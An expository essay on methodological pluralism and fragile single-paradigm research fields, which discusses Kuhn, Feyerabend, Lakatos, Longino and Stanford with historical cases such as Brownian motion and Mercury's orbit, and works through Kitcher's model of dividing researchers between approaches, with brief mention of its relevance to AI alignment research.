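# Methodological Pluralism and the Fragility of Research Fields with a Single Paradigm

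## What are a paradigm, methodological pluralism and a fragile field?

Methodological pluralism is the view that a research field should pursue several different approaches to its problems at the same time. Philosophers and historians of science have argued about it since the 1960s, mostly with examples from physics, chemistry and biology. One argument for it is that if nearly everyone in a field relies on the same central assumptions and one of these is false, they may be slow to notice, and may then have no other approach to turn to. Defenders of concentrating on one approach reply that researchers who keep dividing their effort between rivals never get far with any. Researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend and avoid causing harm) have since applied both arguments to their own young field.

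### Paradigms, normal science and crisis

Most of the vocabulary comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) uses the word "paradigm" for a scientific achievement impressive enough to draw people away from rival schools and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Newton's *Principia* and Ptolemy's *Almagest* were both paradigms. Students who share a paradigm learn from the same worked examples, so they seldom disagree later about fundamentals.

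Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely. One sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two senses, which Kuhn reduced to two in a 1969 postscript. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is a solved problem that serves as a model for solving others. In the wide sense, it is the whole set of theories, methods, model examples and standards that the members of a scientific community share, and from which they learn what to study and what counts as a result. The wide sense is the relevant one for a question about whole fields.

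Kuhn called research within an unquestioned paradigm "normal science". For example, Newton's theory implied that a single number fixes the strength of gravity between any two bodies, but Newton did not need the number and left it open. Physicists measured it about two dozen times between 1741 and 1901, and none of them was testing Newton's theory. A physicist who got an odd value would have looked for a fault in his apparatus, and his colleagues would have doubted his skill.

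An anomaly is a result that violates the expectations of people working in the paradigm and that they cannot reconcile with it. A crisis follows when such failures last so long that the members lose confidence in the paradigm. Ptolemy's astronomy went from anomaly to crisis. It placed the earth at the centre and the planets on combinations of circles, and it predicted their positions very well, though never perfectly. For centuries astronomers did normal science on the remaining discrepancies, and they could always remove any particular one by adjusting the circles. But the system was growing more complicated much faster than it was growing more accurate, and an error corrected in one place tended to reappear in another. By the early sixteenth century many of Europe's best astronomers thought the system was failing at its own traditional problems. Copernicus wrote that the tradition he had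 inherited had produced a monster, and he proposed the system that replaced it.

No sharp line divides an ordinary puzzle from an anomaly that should worry people. Kuhn argues that every theory faces contrary evidence all the time, and that Copernicus saw a refutation where most of Ptolemy's other successors had seen puzzles to solve. The date at which a field found its error is therefore partly a matter of judgement, which makes it harder to measure how long the field took to find it.

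Kuhn wrote in the postscript that a paradigm belongs to a group of practitioners and only indirectly to a subject. The groups he had in mind typically have perhaps a hundred members, and a revolution may involve fewer than twenty-five people. Whether a field has a single paradigm therefore depends on how broadly the field is defined. Physics as a whole has many paradigms, though a specialty within it may have exactly one. Some fields do not yet have a single paradigm. In the first half of the eighteenth century, for example, there were almost as many theories of electricity as there were important experimenters. The word "preparadigmatic", which some alignment researchers apply to their own field, comes from Kuhn's description of such periods.

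### Research programmes

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who worked in London, wanted a unit that would allow for more competition. PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* describes the result as an attempted synthesis of Kuhn with Karl Popper, who held that scientists should give up a theory that fails its tests. *Methodology of scientific research programmes* defines the unit as a series of theories with the same hard core, the central principles that scientists in the programme have decided not to touch. A protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the core. When a prediction fails, the scientists change something in the belt.

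Newton's laws of motion and gravitation formed a hard core of this kind. In the early nineteenth century astronomers found that Uranus strayed from its calculated path. They kept the laws and changed the belt by supposing that an unseen planet further out was pulling on Uranus. From this they predicted a new planet in a particular part of the sky, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune there. Lakatos calls a programme progressive if its successive changes keep leading to predictions of unexpected facts and at least some of those predictions come true. Both conditions are necessary. Astronomers later tried to explain Mercury's irregular orbit in the same way and predicted a planet even closer to the sun, but nobody ever found it.

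A programme that does not meet these conditions is degenerating. Eighteenth-century chemists, for example, held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, yet they knew that some metals gain weight when roasted. Some suggested that phlogiston might have negative weight, which explained the gain but predicted nothing new that chemists could look for. Chemists proposed other repairs too, and by the early 1770s, according to Kuhn, there were almost as many versions of the theory as there were chemists studying gases.

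A programme can have many anomalies without being degenerate. The chemist William Prout hypothesised that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's, and Lakatos described this programme in a section heading as progressing in an ocean of anomalies. The most notorious anomaly was chlorine, with an atomic weight of about 35.5. It took chemists a century to discover that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with different weights. Whether a programme is degenerate depends on how its members deal with anomalies over time, so the judgement usually comes late.

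Kuhn and Lakatos also disagreed about what a healthy field looks like. Kuhn thought that a mature field normally has one paradigm and that two rarely coexist peacefully. Lakatos held that the history of science has been, and ought to be, a history of competing research programmes.

### Monism and pluralism

Monism, the opposite of pluralism, has two definitions that are easily confused. In *Scientific Pluralism Reconsidered*, Massimi defines it as the view that science aims at a single, complete and comprehensive account of the natural world. Ross (2025), in a doctoral thesis at McMaster University, describes it as the view that only one approach to research on a given phenomenon is correct. Someone can hold the first view without the second. For example, a chemist in 1775 might have been certain that only one theory of combustion was true but still have wanted colleagues to work on several,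 because nobody yet knew which.

The claim that science is plural also differs from the claim that it ought to be. There is plenty of evidence that it is plural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) gives the examples of nuclear physicists, who have several models of the atomic nucleus, and climate scientists, who run many different simulations. These examples don't show that the scientists would do worse with fewer models or simulations. The philosopher Hasok Chang argues that science ought to be plural. He wants scientists to cultivate several systems of practice in the same field, both because each yields results that the others do not and because the systems yield further results by interacting. Ross emphasizes the interaction, and argues that science owes its success to friction between approaches and to a striving for truth. On this view, plurality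 does nothing by itself, so a field with ten schools whose members never read each other's work would gain little from having ten.

David Hull, a philosopher of biology, was more sceptical. His review *Scientific Pluralism* discusses a 2006 collection of the same title, whose editors held that only the results of research can show whether some part of the world needs more than one account. Judging from the two areas he knew best, evolutionary theory and biological classification, Hull replied that respectable alternative theories are very hard to find. For instance, biologists had produced over twenty explanations of why sex evolved, and the contributor who wrote about them examined three. He also expected science to slow down appreciably if scientists became more pluralist, and he preferred to let the degree of pluralism vary with the state of the field. The scarcity he reports is awkward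 for pluralists, but it has two possible causes. Nature may permit few serious rivals, or few people may spend the years it takes to make a rival respectable, and we can't tell which by counting the existing theories.

Pluralists also disagree about how long a field should keep several approaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two positions, using the philosopher Sandra Mitchell's terms. Under "competitive" pluralism, a community keeps several lines of research open only until it can identify the right one. "Compatible" pluralism treats the variety as permanent because the subject is too complex for any one account. Health inequalities may call for compatible pluralism, because social and molecular epidemiologists explain them at different levels and neither explanation need replace the other.

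The argument from risk draws mainly on temporary pluralism. It holds that a rival approach is useful as a backup, which must still work when the main approach fails. Two compatible approaches that answer different questions may not back each other up in this way. For example, if molecular epidemiologists discovered that one of their central methods was unsound, social epidemiologists could not take over their work.

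Methodological pluralism is different from value pluralism, the ethical thesis that there are several irreducible goods, and from "pluralistic alignment", the project of building AI that serves people with differing values. It is also different from demographic diversity among researchers, which matters here only where it changes which approaches people pursue.

### Four levels at which research can be plural

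Adam Shimi, who wrote about alignment research methods while at the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes four levels at which researchers can have one option or many.

The lowest level is the individual's toolkit. One team of archaeologists used a very mixed set of tools on a single question, the reconstruction of a fifth-century human sacrifice at the Maya city of Tikal. They combined the pathology of the burnt bones with isotope measurements that showed where the two victims came from, then used colonial-era texts, oral narratives, architecture and iconography to interpret the rite. In Shimi's view, Einstein and Boltzmann managed with far fewer tools.

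Pluralism at the level of approaches means that different people tackle the same problem in different ways. When chemists first passed a current through water in 1800, hydrogen came off at one wire and oxygen at the other. If electricity was breaking up water molecules, it was unclear why the two gases appeared inches apart. Some chemists said that the current carried one of the gases invisibly across. Others proposed that chains of molecules swapped partners between the wires, and Johann Ritter denied that water was breaking up at all. Chang argues that the later theory of ions depended on chemists having kept several systems going, because Svante Arrhenius built it from pieces of three of them.

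Operationalisation, the next level up, covers the choices that make a vague problem precise. Nineteenth-century chemists could measure that one gram of hydrogen combines with eight of oxygen, but they could not tell from this whether water is HO, with oxygen atoms eight times as heavy as hydrogen atoms, or H₂O, with oxygen atoms sixteen times as heavy. They needed the atomic weights to work out the formula, but the weights depended on the formula. Different groups made "atom" precise through weights, gas volumes, electrolysis or the substitution of one element for another in compounds, and by the 1860s they had converged on roughly the modern system. Comparative linguists, by contrast, have reconstructed much of the sound system of Proto-Indo-European with a single operationalisation, which attributes similarities between languages to common descent and differences mostly to sound change.

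The highest level is the problem itself. Shimi is wary of variety here because people who can choose between problems drift towards the easier ones, and he could not find a clear historical case where variety had helped.

Shimi also offers a rule of thumb for when variety is useful. A mixed toolkit is worth having when the evidence is thinly scattered, several approaches when it is found in more than one place, and several operationalisations when more than one of them is reasonably productive. The rule is sensible, but researchers starting work in a field do not know where its evidence lies, and he concedes that the criteria are not yet usable.

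The levels are useful because a field can be uniform at one level and varied at another. Classical mechanics is a single approach with three formulations, Newtonian, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, each convenient for different problems. Kuhn noted that chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century all worked with the same laws of combining weights but disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. Two careful observers could disagree about whether such a field has one paradigm. Shimi places the dispute over paradigms mainly at the level of operationalisation.

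### What makes a field fragile

A field is fragile if its members share an assumption that would leave them in serious trouble if it were false. This can happen in two ways, which need separate evidence.

The members may fail to detect the error. In the 1930s physicists and chemists bombarded uranium with neutrons and tested mainly for elements close to uranium in weight, because they expected to find those. Some of the nuclei were splitting into much lighter ones, including barium. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported the barium in 1939, after almost five years of such experiments, and Kuhn records that they still allowed that a series of strange accidents might have deceived them. The field then recovered quickly, as Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch published a physical explanation within weeks, using a model of the nucleus that physicists already had.

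A field's members may also know that something is wrong and be unable to recover. Complaints about Ptolemy's system go back at least to the thirteenth century, when Alfonso X of Castile remarked that he could have given God good advice about the design of the universe, but Copernicus did not publish his alternative until 1543. Kuhn argued that scientists do not abandon a paradigm until they have another to put in its place, so how long they wait depends on whether anyone has a developed alternative. Aristarchus had put the sun at the centre in the third century BC, but without eighteen centuries of work behind it, his suggestion was of little use to a working astronomer.

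Both parts are testable, at least roughly. To test detection, one can measure the time from the first contrary evidence to its general acknowledgement, and compare fields with and without rival approaches. To test recovery, one can measure the time from acknowledgement to a working replacement. One can also assess recovery in advance by checking whether anyone is developing another approach. Detection is harder to assess in advance because nobody can list the errors a field has not yet noticed.

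Fragility describes what would happen to a field if its assumptions were false. Decades of success are therefore weak evidence that a field is robust, because a fragile field whose assumptions happen to be true would have the same record. Having many approaches does not guarantee robustness either. If a dozen groups attack a problem in different ways but all make it precise in the same way, an error in that shared step affects all of them.

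## Can a field find the faults in its paradigm without a rival?

Kuhn believed that researchers committed to one paradigm will eventually find its faults through their own work. Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher of science who overlapped with him at Berkeley around 1960, believed that they would miss some of the faults unless somebody was also developing a rival. He recommended "proliferation", the practice of inventing and developing theories that contradict the accepted one, even when the accepted one is doing well.

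His argument needs four premises:

1. Some facts contradict an accepted theory, but researchers who use only that theory cannot establish that they do.
2. A rival theory can make it possible to establish this.
3. Such facts are common enough, or important enough, to justify the cost of developing rivals in advance.
4. Researchers cannot build a rival quickly once they need one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Feyerabend defended premises 1 and 2 mainly with one example from physics, which he borrowed from David Bohm.

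### Brownian motion and the second law

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw through his microscope that tiny particles from pollen grains in water jiggled about and never came to rest. Physicists later found this hard to reconcile with the second law of thermodynamics. As they understood the law in the nineteenth century, nothing can keep drawing heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turn it into motion with no other effect. Physicists call an imaginary device that could do this, such as a ship that drives itself by cooling the sea, a perpetual motion machine of the second kind. The resistance of the water ought to stop a Brownian particle almost at once. If the heat of the water keeps it moving, the particle is such a machine and the law is not strictly true.

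Feyerabend's 1962 essay *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* considers how a physicist who knew only thermodynamics could have proved that Brownian motion violates the second law. The physicist would have had to follow the exact path of a particle suspended in water to calculate the changes in its kinetic energy and the energy it spent pushing through the water. He would also have had to measure the heat leaving the water precisely enough to show that the two amounts matched. Neither measurement was possible. The particle's average kinetic energy at room temperature is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules, far too little to detect as a loss of heat. A defender of the second law could therefore always suppose that the energy came from somewhere else, such as small currents that light or uneven heating had set up in the water.

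The kinetic theory, on which heat is the motion of molecules, gave physicists another way in. According to this theory, molecules hit the particle unevenly from all sides, and the second law holds only on average. In 1905 Albert Einstein used the theory to calculate how far a particle should wander in a given time:

⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηaN)

The left-hand side is the average of the squared displacement along one direction. On the right, R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, t the time, η the viscosity of the liquid, a the radius of the particle and N the number of molecules in a mole. For a particle a thousandth of a millimetre across in water, Einstein calculated a typical displacement of about 0.8 thousandths of a millimetre in a second and 6 thousandths in a minute. To test the formula, an experimenter only has to record the particle's position at the start and end of each interval,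 without tracing its path in between or measuring any heat.

Jean Perrin confirmed Einstein's predictions in Paris between 1908 and 1911. Sirtes and Oberheim, in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*, treat this as a crucial experiment, because Einstein had said in advance that if the predictions failed, it would be a weighty argument against the kinetic theory. Over the following years, opponents of the theory accepted it, including the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who had rejected atoms and regarded energy as fundamental. Physicists kept the second law but restricted it to systems large enough that the fluctuations don't matter.

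Feyerabend concluded that scientists should test sets of theories that agree about the known facts but contradict each other elsewhere. He was arguing against philosophers who required a new theory to be consistent with well-confirmed older ones. The kinetic theory would have failed that requirement, since it contradicted the strict second law of thermodynamics. If two theories fit every observation made so far, the observations give no reason to prefer either, and anyone who rejects the newer theory for contradicting the older one favours the older only because it came first.

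*Feyerabend's Theoretical Pluralism* (2021) emphasises that even false and unsuccessful theories can help scientists evaluate the accepted one. A rival that would not work as a backup if the accepted theory failed may still prompt someone to make a revealing measurement.

### Did physicists need the kinetic theory?

Ronald Laymon (1977), in *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts*, argued that the example does not support premise 1. In his view, physicists did not need an alternative theory to justify a description of Brownian motion that directly refutes thermodynamics, and they did not think at the time that they did. His evidence was a series of experiments that the French physicist Louis Georges Gouy began publishing in 1888. Gouy examined possible outside causes of the motion and found that it did not vary with any of them. He concluded, seventeen years before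 Einstein's paper, that the motion went on in a closed system, contrary to the second law.

S. G. Couvalis defended Feyerabend in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion* (1988). He argued that nobody had refuted the second law before the kinetic theory's predictions were confirmed, and that nobody could have refuted it without confirming a rival theory's remarkable predictions. An experimenter can rule out only the causes he has thought of. Gouy published his first results seven years before the discovery of X-rays, so an unknown source of energy was a real possibility.

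Sirtes and Oberheim add that Gouy was a fervent atomist, and they claim he could reach his conclusion only because he already believed the rival theory. I would not put much weight on this reply if it were the only one.

Gouy's beliefs may explain why he did the experiments, but a physicist with no opinion about atoms could have repeated them and drawn the same conclusion. If merely believing in atoms counts as having a rival theory, premise 1 becomes almost impossible to refute, because most people who doubt a theory have some idea of what might replace it.

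The reception of Gouy's work is better evidence. Even after his experiments, according to Sirtes and Oberheim, the most widely accepted explanation was Sigmund Exner's, that small currents in the liquid moved the particles. Henri Poincaré described the experiments in a lecture in 1904 but added that nothing yet proved that the principles of thermodynamics would have to change. Within about eight years of Einstein's paper, most of the doubters had changed their minds. Laymon himself allows that a successful alternative lends support to a description that refutes the old theory. Both sides can therefore agree that the kinetic theory helped, though they dispute whether it was indispensable. The delay matters more than this dispute for the fragility of a field. Sixty years passed between Brown's report and Gouy's conclusion, and about another twenty-five before physicists generally accepted it.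 Nobody can know how much longer they would have taken without the kinetic theory.

Sirtes and Oberheim argue that even one such case shows Kuhn's account to be wrong. That is a fair objection to the claim that normal science always generates its own anomalies, but premise 3 is about how often rivals are needed, and one case is little evidence of that. Feyerabend himself usually recognised only three transitions in physics between theories so different that their basic concepts exclude each other.

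Feyerabend also argued on moral grounds that encouraging variety of opinion is the only policy compatible with a humanitarian outlook. Bschir (2024), in *Feyerabend’s humanitarian pluralism and its relevance for science-based policy*, finds no systematic defence of this claim in Feyerabend's writings, so the case for proliferation depends on the argument that it helps detect errors.

### Kuhn's defence of commitment

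Kuhn's side of the dispute needs three premises of its own:

5. Researchers who take a paradigm for granted work out its predictions in more detail, and test them more precisely, than researchers who keep debating it.
6. This precision eventually exposes the paradigm's serious faults.
7. Members of a community differ in how seriously they take a fault, so some of them will look for an alternative while the others carry on.

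Kuhn wrote that "anomaly appears only against the background provided by the paradigm," and the orbit of Mercury is an example. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slowly from one orbit to the next. When astronomers used Newton's theory to calculate how much of the shift the other planets cause, they were left with a remainder of about 43 seconds of arc per century, little more than a hundredth of a degree. They needed generations of work on Newtonian astronomy, but no rival theory of gravity, to notice so small a discrepancy. Hahn and Strassmann likewise found barium in their uranium samples without a rival theory of the nucleus.

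But scientists can notice a mismatch without concluding that the paradigm is at fault. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit from 1859 and spent decades looking for causes that would leave Newton's theory intact. They came to see the orbit as evidence against the theory only after 1915, when Einstein derived the missing 43 arcseconds per century from general relativity. They had found the anomaly through precise work within the paradigm, but they needed a rival theory to understand what it meant. Kuhn could accept this, since he held that scientists never abandon a paradigm without another to replace it. He disagreed with Feyerabend about whether anyone should start developing the replacement before a crisis.

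In 1961 and 1962, Feyerabend argued this point in four long letters about a draft of Kuhn's book. Chang (2024) reconstructs the exchange in *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism*. Feyerabend objected that normal science turns up anomalies only in certain directions, and that if crises are valuable because they lead to revolutions, Kuhn should welcome rival theories, which bring crises on sooner. In 1970 he asked where competing theories would come from in a crisis if everyone had been working on the same one. This question supports premise 4. Einstein, for example, could draw on some forty years of work on the kinetic theory of gases, which Maxwell and Boltzmann had developed by the 1860s.

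Feyerabend also makes a historical claim in the letters that contradicts premise 6. He could not find a single crisis that had come about solely, or almost solely, because scientists pursued one dominant paradigm. He thought Kuhn had overlooked the rivals by counting several paradigms as one. Mid-nineteenth-century physics, for example, contained mechanics, thermodynamics and electrodynamics, which were incompatible with one another, and the conflict between electrodynamics and mechanics led to special relativity. If Feyerabend was right, some of Kuhn's best examples of self-correction come from fields that already had several paradigms. That would weaken Kuhn's case, but it would also leave few true single-paradigm fields in which to look for the failures Feyerabend predicted. Chang, himself a pluralist, concludes that even Kuhn's normal science can last only in a wider setting that contains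 rivals.

Feyerabend argued further that a theory without rivals becomes harder to fault over time. Its supporters settle on standard methods for making observations and interpreting them. Their terminology becomes fixed, newcomers learn it early, and people gradually lose the ability to imagine an alternative. When a result does not fit, supporters add a special hypothesis to explain it or put it aside for later. His example was the theory of witchcraft, which survived this way for a long time.

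Witchcraft differs from celestial mechanics, though, because a believer could explain any misfortune after the event, whereas an astronomer who was wrong by 43 seconds of arc could not easily hide it. Feyerabend insisted that physics has no special protection, but this difference suggests a condition on premise 6. Commitment to one paradigm exposes faults if its predictions are precise enough to fail visibly, but researchers working with vague predictions can go on for a long time without learning that anything is wrong.

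### The essential tension and the spreading of risk

Kuhn wanted scientists to be able to question their tradition as well as follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* notes that he took the title of his 1977 collection, *The Essential Tension*, from one of his earliest essays. He gave the essay as a lecture at a 1959 conference on scientific creativity, where other speakers had praised "divergent thinking", the readiness to go off in new directions. Kuhn replied that scientists need convergent thinking just as much, because people who know a tradition thoroughly are the ones who can tell when something has gone wrong with it. The tension is between these two kinds of thinking. He added in a note that, strictly speaking, the professional group has to do both at once, but an individual scientist does not have to.

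In the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn explained how a group might find the faults in its paradigm without a rival. Scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness but apply them differently, so two competent people can disagree about whether an anomaly is worth worrying about. Kuhn thought this disagreement was useful. Most anomalies have ordinary explanations and most new theories are wrong, so science would stop if everyone reacted to every anomaly, but if nobody reacted, there would be few revolutions or none. Differences in individual judgement may therefore be a community's way of spreading its risk. Philosophers later turned this idea into formal models of how a field should divide its effort.

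A field without a rival paradigm is more likely to question its own if its members judge anomalies independently. Suppose that a specialty has a hundred members and that each has a 2 per cent chance of treating a certain anomaly as a reason to look for another theory. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does so is about 13 per cent. If their training leads them all to the same decision, it is 98 per cent. The shared training that Kuhn described gives some reason to expect the chance to be nearer 98 per cent for the field's deepest assumptions. Even if some members do dissent, they also need jobs and equipment to pursue another theory.

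### Lakatos and the programme that falls behind

Lakatos wanted both a protected hard core and competing programmes, which put him between Kuhn and Feyerabend, but he went further than Feyerabend on testing. As Chang describes it, Lakatos held that testing always compares theories, so scientists can never refute a theory absolutely and can only judge which research programme copes better with the evidence. If so, premise 1 applies to every fault a theory has, and researchers in a field with only one theory could not properly test it at all. This seems too strong as a description of what scientists do, since the astronomers who measured Mercury's orbit learned something important with only one theory of gravity. It is more plausible as a description of how scientists decide to give up a theory.

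Lakatos also allowed scientists to stay with a programme after a rival had overtaken it, as long as they were honest about its poor record. The kinetic theory shows why this might be wise. In the 1890s it gave the wrong heat capacities for common gases, and Ostwald accused the atomists of inventing hypotheses that nobody could demonstrate by experiment. If all physicists had given up on the theory then, Einstein would have had much less to work with in 1905.

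This permission has no time limit. Feyerabend complained that a rule that always allows scientists to wait a little longer can never require them to stop. Lakatos did accept that journals could refuse to publish work from a failing programme and that foundations could refuse to fund it. But if they all refuse at once, the programme disappears, and the field loses the rival that his view of testing requires.

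### Assumptions that everyone shares

Helen Longino, an American philosopher of science, reached a related conclusion without asking for rival theories. Her starting point is that an observation supports a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) she discusses the chipped stones that anthropologists find at early human sites. Those who assumed that men's hunting had driven human evolution took them for hunting tools, while those who stressed women's gathering took them for tools used on plants. Longino worried, as Levisohn (2001) recounts, about what protects the choice of theories from subjective elements hidden in such assumptions. Her argument adds a premise to the dispute:

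8. People who all share a background assumption are unlikely to notice that they are making it, so critics who do not share it are needed to bring it into the open.

Longino proposed four conditions for effective criticism. A community needs public venues for criticism, and Lee and Schunn give journals and conferences as examples. Its members must respond to criticism with new data and arguments, and change their beliefs where necessary. They need shared standards that both critics and defenders can appeal to. They must also grant each other "tempered" equality of intellectual authority, so that an argument does not win because of its author's power, although competence still counts. Rolin (2021) notes that Longino also considers a diversity of perspectives necessary.

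These conditions may be easier to meet than Feyerabend's demand. A statistician can show psychologists that their samples are too small without having a theory of the mind. But the requirement of shared standards is a problem, because a paradigm in Kuhn's wide sense includes the field's standards. If one of those standards is mistaken, critics who have to appeal to it may be unable to show that it is. Longino answers that a community can question one standard while holding the others fixed. This works when the others are sound and independent enough to reveal the fault, but a field in which nearly everything rests on the same assumption may have no such standards.

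Her conditions also distinguish having rivals from taking up criticism. One field may have rival schools that ignore each other's criticism, while another has a single approach but a strong tradition of inviting outsiders to attack it. Premise 8 gives some reason to expect the second field to find its errors sooner.

### Theories that nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford, another American philosopher, drew attention to a limit that affects pluralists as well. Scientists often argue by elimination: they list the possible explanations, rule out all but one and accept the survivor. The method is safe only if the true explanation was on the list. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) Stanford argued from the historical record that it often was not. Votsis, in a review of the book, sets out the central claim, which is the last premise in the dispute:

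9. Throughout history, scientists have failed to think of alternative theories that the evidence available to them supported roughly as well as the theories they accepted.

Stanford's main cases come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin, for instance, supposed that every part of the body sends tiny particles to the reproductive organs, and that these particles build the corresponding parts of the child. On Stanford's reading, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Comparing the theories he did consider could not have revealed the omission.

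One common reply is that later theories usually keep the parts of earlier ones that made them successful. Engineers, for example, still use the second law of thermodynamics to design engines and refrigerators, even though Perrin's results showed that it is not strictly true. An alternative nobody has thought of might therefore replace a theory but leave most of its practical results intact. A field's fragility then depends on which of its results rely on the mistaken part of the theory. The reply is convincing for thermodynamics but less so for Darwin's theory of hereditary particles, because later biologists kept very little of it.

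*Should a historically motivated anti-realist be a Stanfordite?* (2019) raises a narrower objection, that Stanford cannot count theories whose successors somebody had already conceived. That excludes some of the best-known upheavals in science. Aristarchus, for example, had proposed a sun-centred system before Copernicus, so astronomers had neglected the idea rather than failed to conceive it. A field can fund a known alternative that it has neglected, but if it lacks the right idea, it has to encourage people to search without knowing what they are looking for. Mizrahi objects instead that Stanford's reasoning undermines Stanford's own position, because philosophers too may have failed to think of serious objections to their views. Even if this objection succeeds against Stanford's philosophy of science, a research field still has reason to worry about ideas it has missed.

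If premise 9 is true, it supports looking for new theories, but it also makes having several rival theories less reassuring, because five competing schools may all have overlooked the same possibility.

### Which premises could evidence settle?

Most of the nine premises are at least partly historical, but they need different kinds of evidence. Premise 2, that a rival can help to establish a fault, needs only one good case, and Brownian motion is one. Premise 1 is harder to establish because it contains the word "cannot". Historians can show that physicists did not accept a refutation until they had a rival, but this does not rule out the possibility of a cleverer experiment.

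Testing premise 3, on how often such cases arise, and premise 6, on whether precision exposes serious faults, requires counting cases. Someone would have to sample overturned theories without regard to how their errors were found, and record whether the decisive anomaly in each case came from routine work or from a rival's prediction. Kuhn and Feyerabend expected opposite results, but both argued from selected episodes. Historians would first have to agree on what counts as a separate paradigm. Otherwise, the two sides could interpret the same episode in opposite ways, as they did with nineteenth-century physics.

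The time it takes to build a rival (premise 4) is easier to measure, since historians can date the first proposal of a theory and its first successful test against the accepted one. They can check whether scientists differ in their reactions to anomalies (premise 7) by looking at who changed direction after an anomaly appeared and who did not. Premise 5, that commitment produces precision, may reverse cause and effect. Precise fields may have a single paradigm because their early success persuaded everyone to join.

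Longino's premise that outsiders notice what insiders miss can be tested by comparing communities with more and less varied membership, provided that somebody can identify the errors independently. Stanford's premise is a historical claim when applied to past theories. Extending it to the theories that scientists accept today is an inference that no one can check directly until the missing alternatives turn up.

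Even a complete historical record would not settle whether a field is better off with rival paradigms. Suppose it showed that fields with rivals find their errors ten years sooner but solve their ordinary problems at half the speed. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors do while they remain undetected, which differs greatly from field to field.

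## When should a field split its effort between approaches?

When some researchers develop a rival approach, fewer work on the leading one, so it progresses more slowly. Philosophers have built simple mathematical models to find out when this tradeoff is worthwhile. Most of these models build on a paper by Philip Kitcher, who noticed that choices that are reasonable for each scientist can be bad for science as a whole.

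Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines the chemists of 1787. On the morning of 23 April, the phlogiston theory has a probability of 0.51 given the evidence, and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry has a probability of 0.49. At noon Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the probabilities. If every chemist believes the better-supported theory and works on it, the whole profession switches to Lavoisier's theory as soon as the news arrives. No individual chemist has made a mistake, but Kitcher calls this a badly run community. Anyone with the power to assign chemists to theories would have kept some on each while the evidence was so close.

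Kitcher accepts that a chemist can believe one theory and work on another, but doubts that this distinction helps someone who cares only about reaching the truth herself, because working out a theory that is probably false will probably lead her to more falsehoods. It makes sense for her to work on such a theory only as a member of a group, so that the group does not miss the less likely possibility.

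The forum post *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* objects that rational chemists would suspend judgement if the probabilities of two theories were 0.51 and 0.49, and that people who want the truth would then explore both. That seems right for near ties. It is less convincing when everyone agrees that one theory is far ahead, and it doesn't tell anyone how many people should work on the other. A chemist commented that supporters of phlogiston and of oxygen would have wanted to do the same experiments, those for which the two theories predicted different results. The author replied that geologists who think volcanoes killed the dinosaurs dig at different sites from those who suspect a meteor. The problem of dividing effort therefore arises only where the approaches require different work.

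### Finding the best split

Kitcher works mainly with methods for solving a problem, because the algebra is simpler than for theories. In his example, which resembles the search for the structure of DNA, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or guess at the structure by building models. Everyone agrees that an individual chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays, and the problem remains unsolved.

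To work out how many of them should have built models, he gives each method a function p(n), the probability that it delivers the answer if n researchers work on it. Kitcher calls this a return function, and Michael Strevens, a philosopher who extended his work, calls it a success function. It is zero when nobody uses the method, and it rises with the number of researchers towards a ceiling, which is the chance that the method would work given unlimited effort. Suppose that at most one of two methods, A and B, can succeed. If a field of N researchers puts n of them on A and the rest on B, its chance of finding the answer is

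P = p_A(n) + p_B(N − n)

A planner should keep moving people to whichever method would gain more from another researcher, until an extra researcher would add the same amount to either. Economists call this condition equal marginal returns. It identifies the best split as long as each new researcher on a method adds less than the one before.

In this example with invented numbers, exactly one of two approaches can succeed, and nobody knows which. The probability is 0.6 that it is A and 0.4 that it is B. If n researchers work on the approach that can succeed, their chance of success is 1 − e^(−0.3n), so each additional researcher cuts the remaining chance of failure by about 26 per cent.

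The first researcher should work on A, where she adds 0.156 to the field's chance of success, compared with 0.104 on B. The second should join her, because he adds 0.115 on A and only 0.104 on B. Two researchers have a better chance together on A (0.271) than split between the approaches (0.259). A third would add only 0.085 on A, so she should work on B, where she would add 0.104. If the field keeps assigning people this way, twenty researchers end up with eleven on A and nine on B, and their chance of success is about 0.95. If all twenty work on A, their chance is about 0.60, because they are almost certain to succeed if A can work but have no chance otherwise.

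Kitcher derives the general result for functions of this shape. If a and b are the ceilings for the two methods and k is the rate at which they respond to effort (0.3 in the illustration), the best number of researchers for A is

n = N/2 + (ln a − ln b) / 2k

and the field should split if ln a − ln b is less than kN. In other words, splitting makes sense when the field is large, when the methods respond quickly to effort or when their prospects are close. The formula also has a surprising consequence. In the illustration A should have about 1.35 more researchers than B, however large the field becomes. A field of a hundred should therefore put 51 on A and 49 on B, because by then both approaches have so many people that another one hardly matters.

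The condition for splitting is easy to meet, but the gain may be small, because a backup can never add more to the chance of success than the chance that the main approach will fail. If A's chance is 0.9 and B's is 0.1, the best split of twenty researchers is fourteen and six, which raises the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.97. At 0.99 and 0.01, the best split still puts two researchers on B, but they add only about a quarter of a percentage point.

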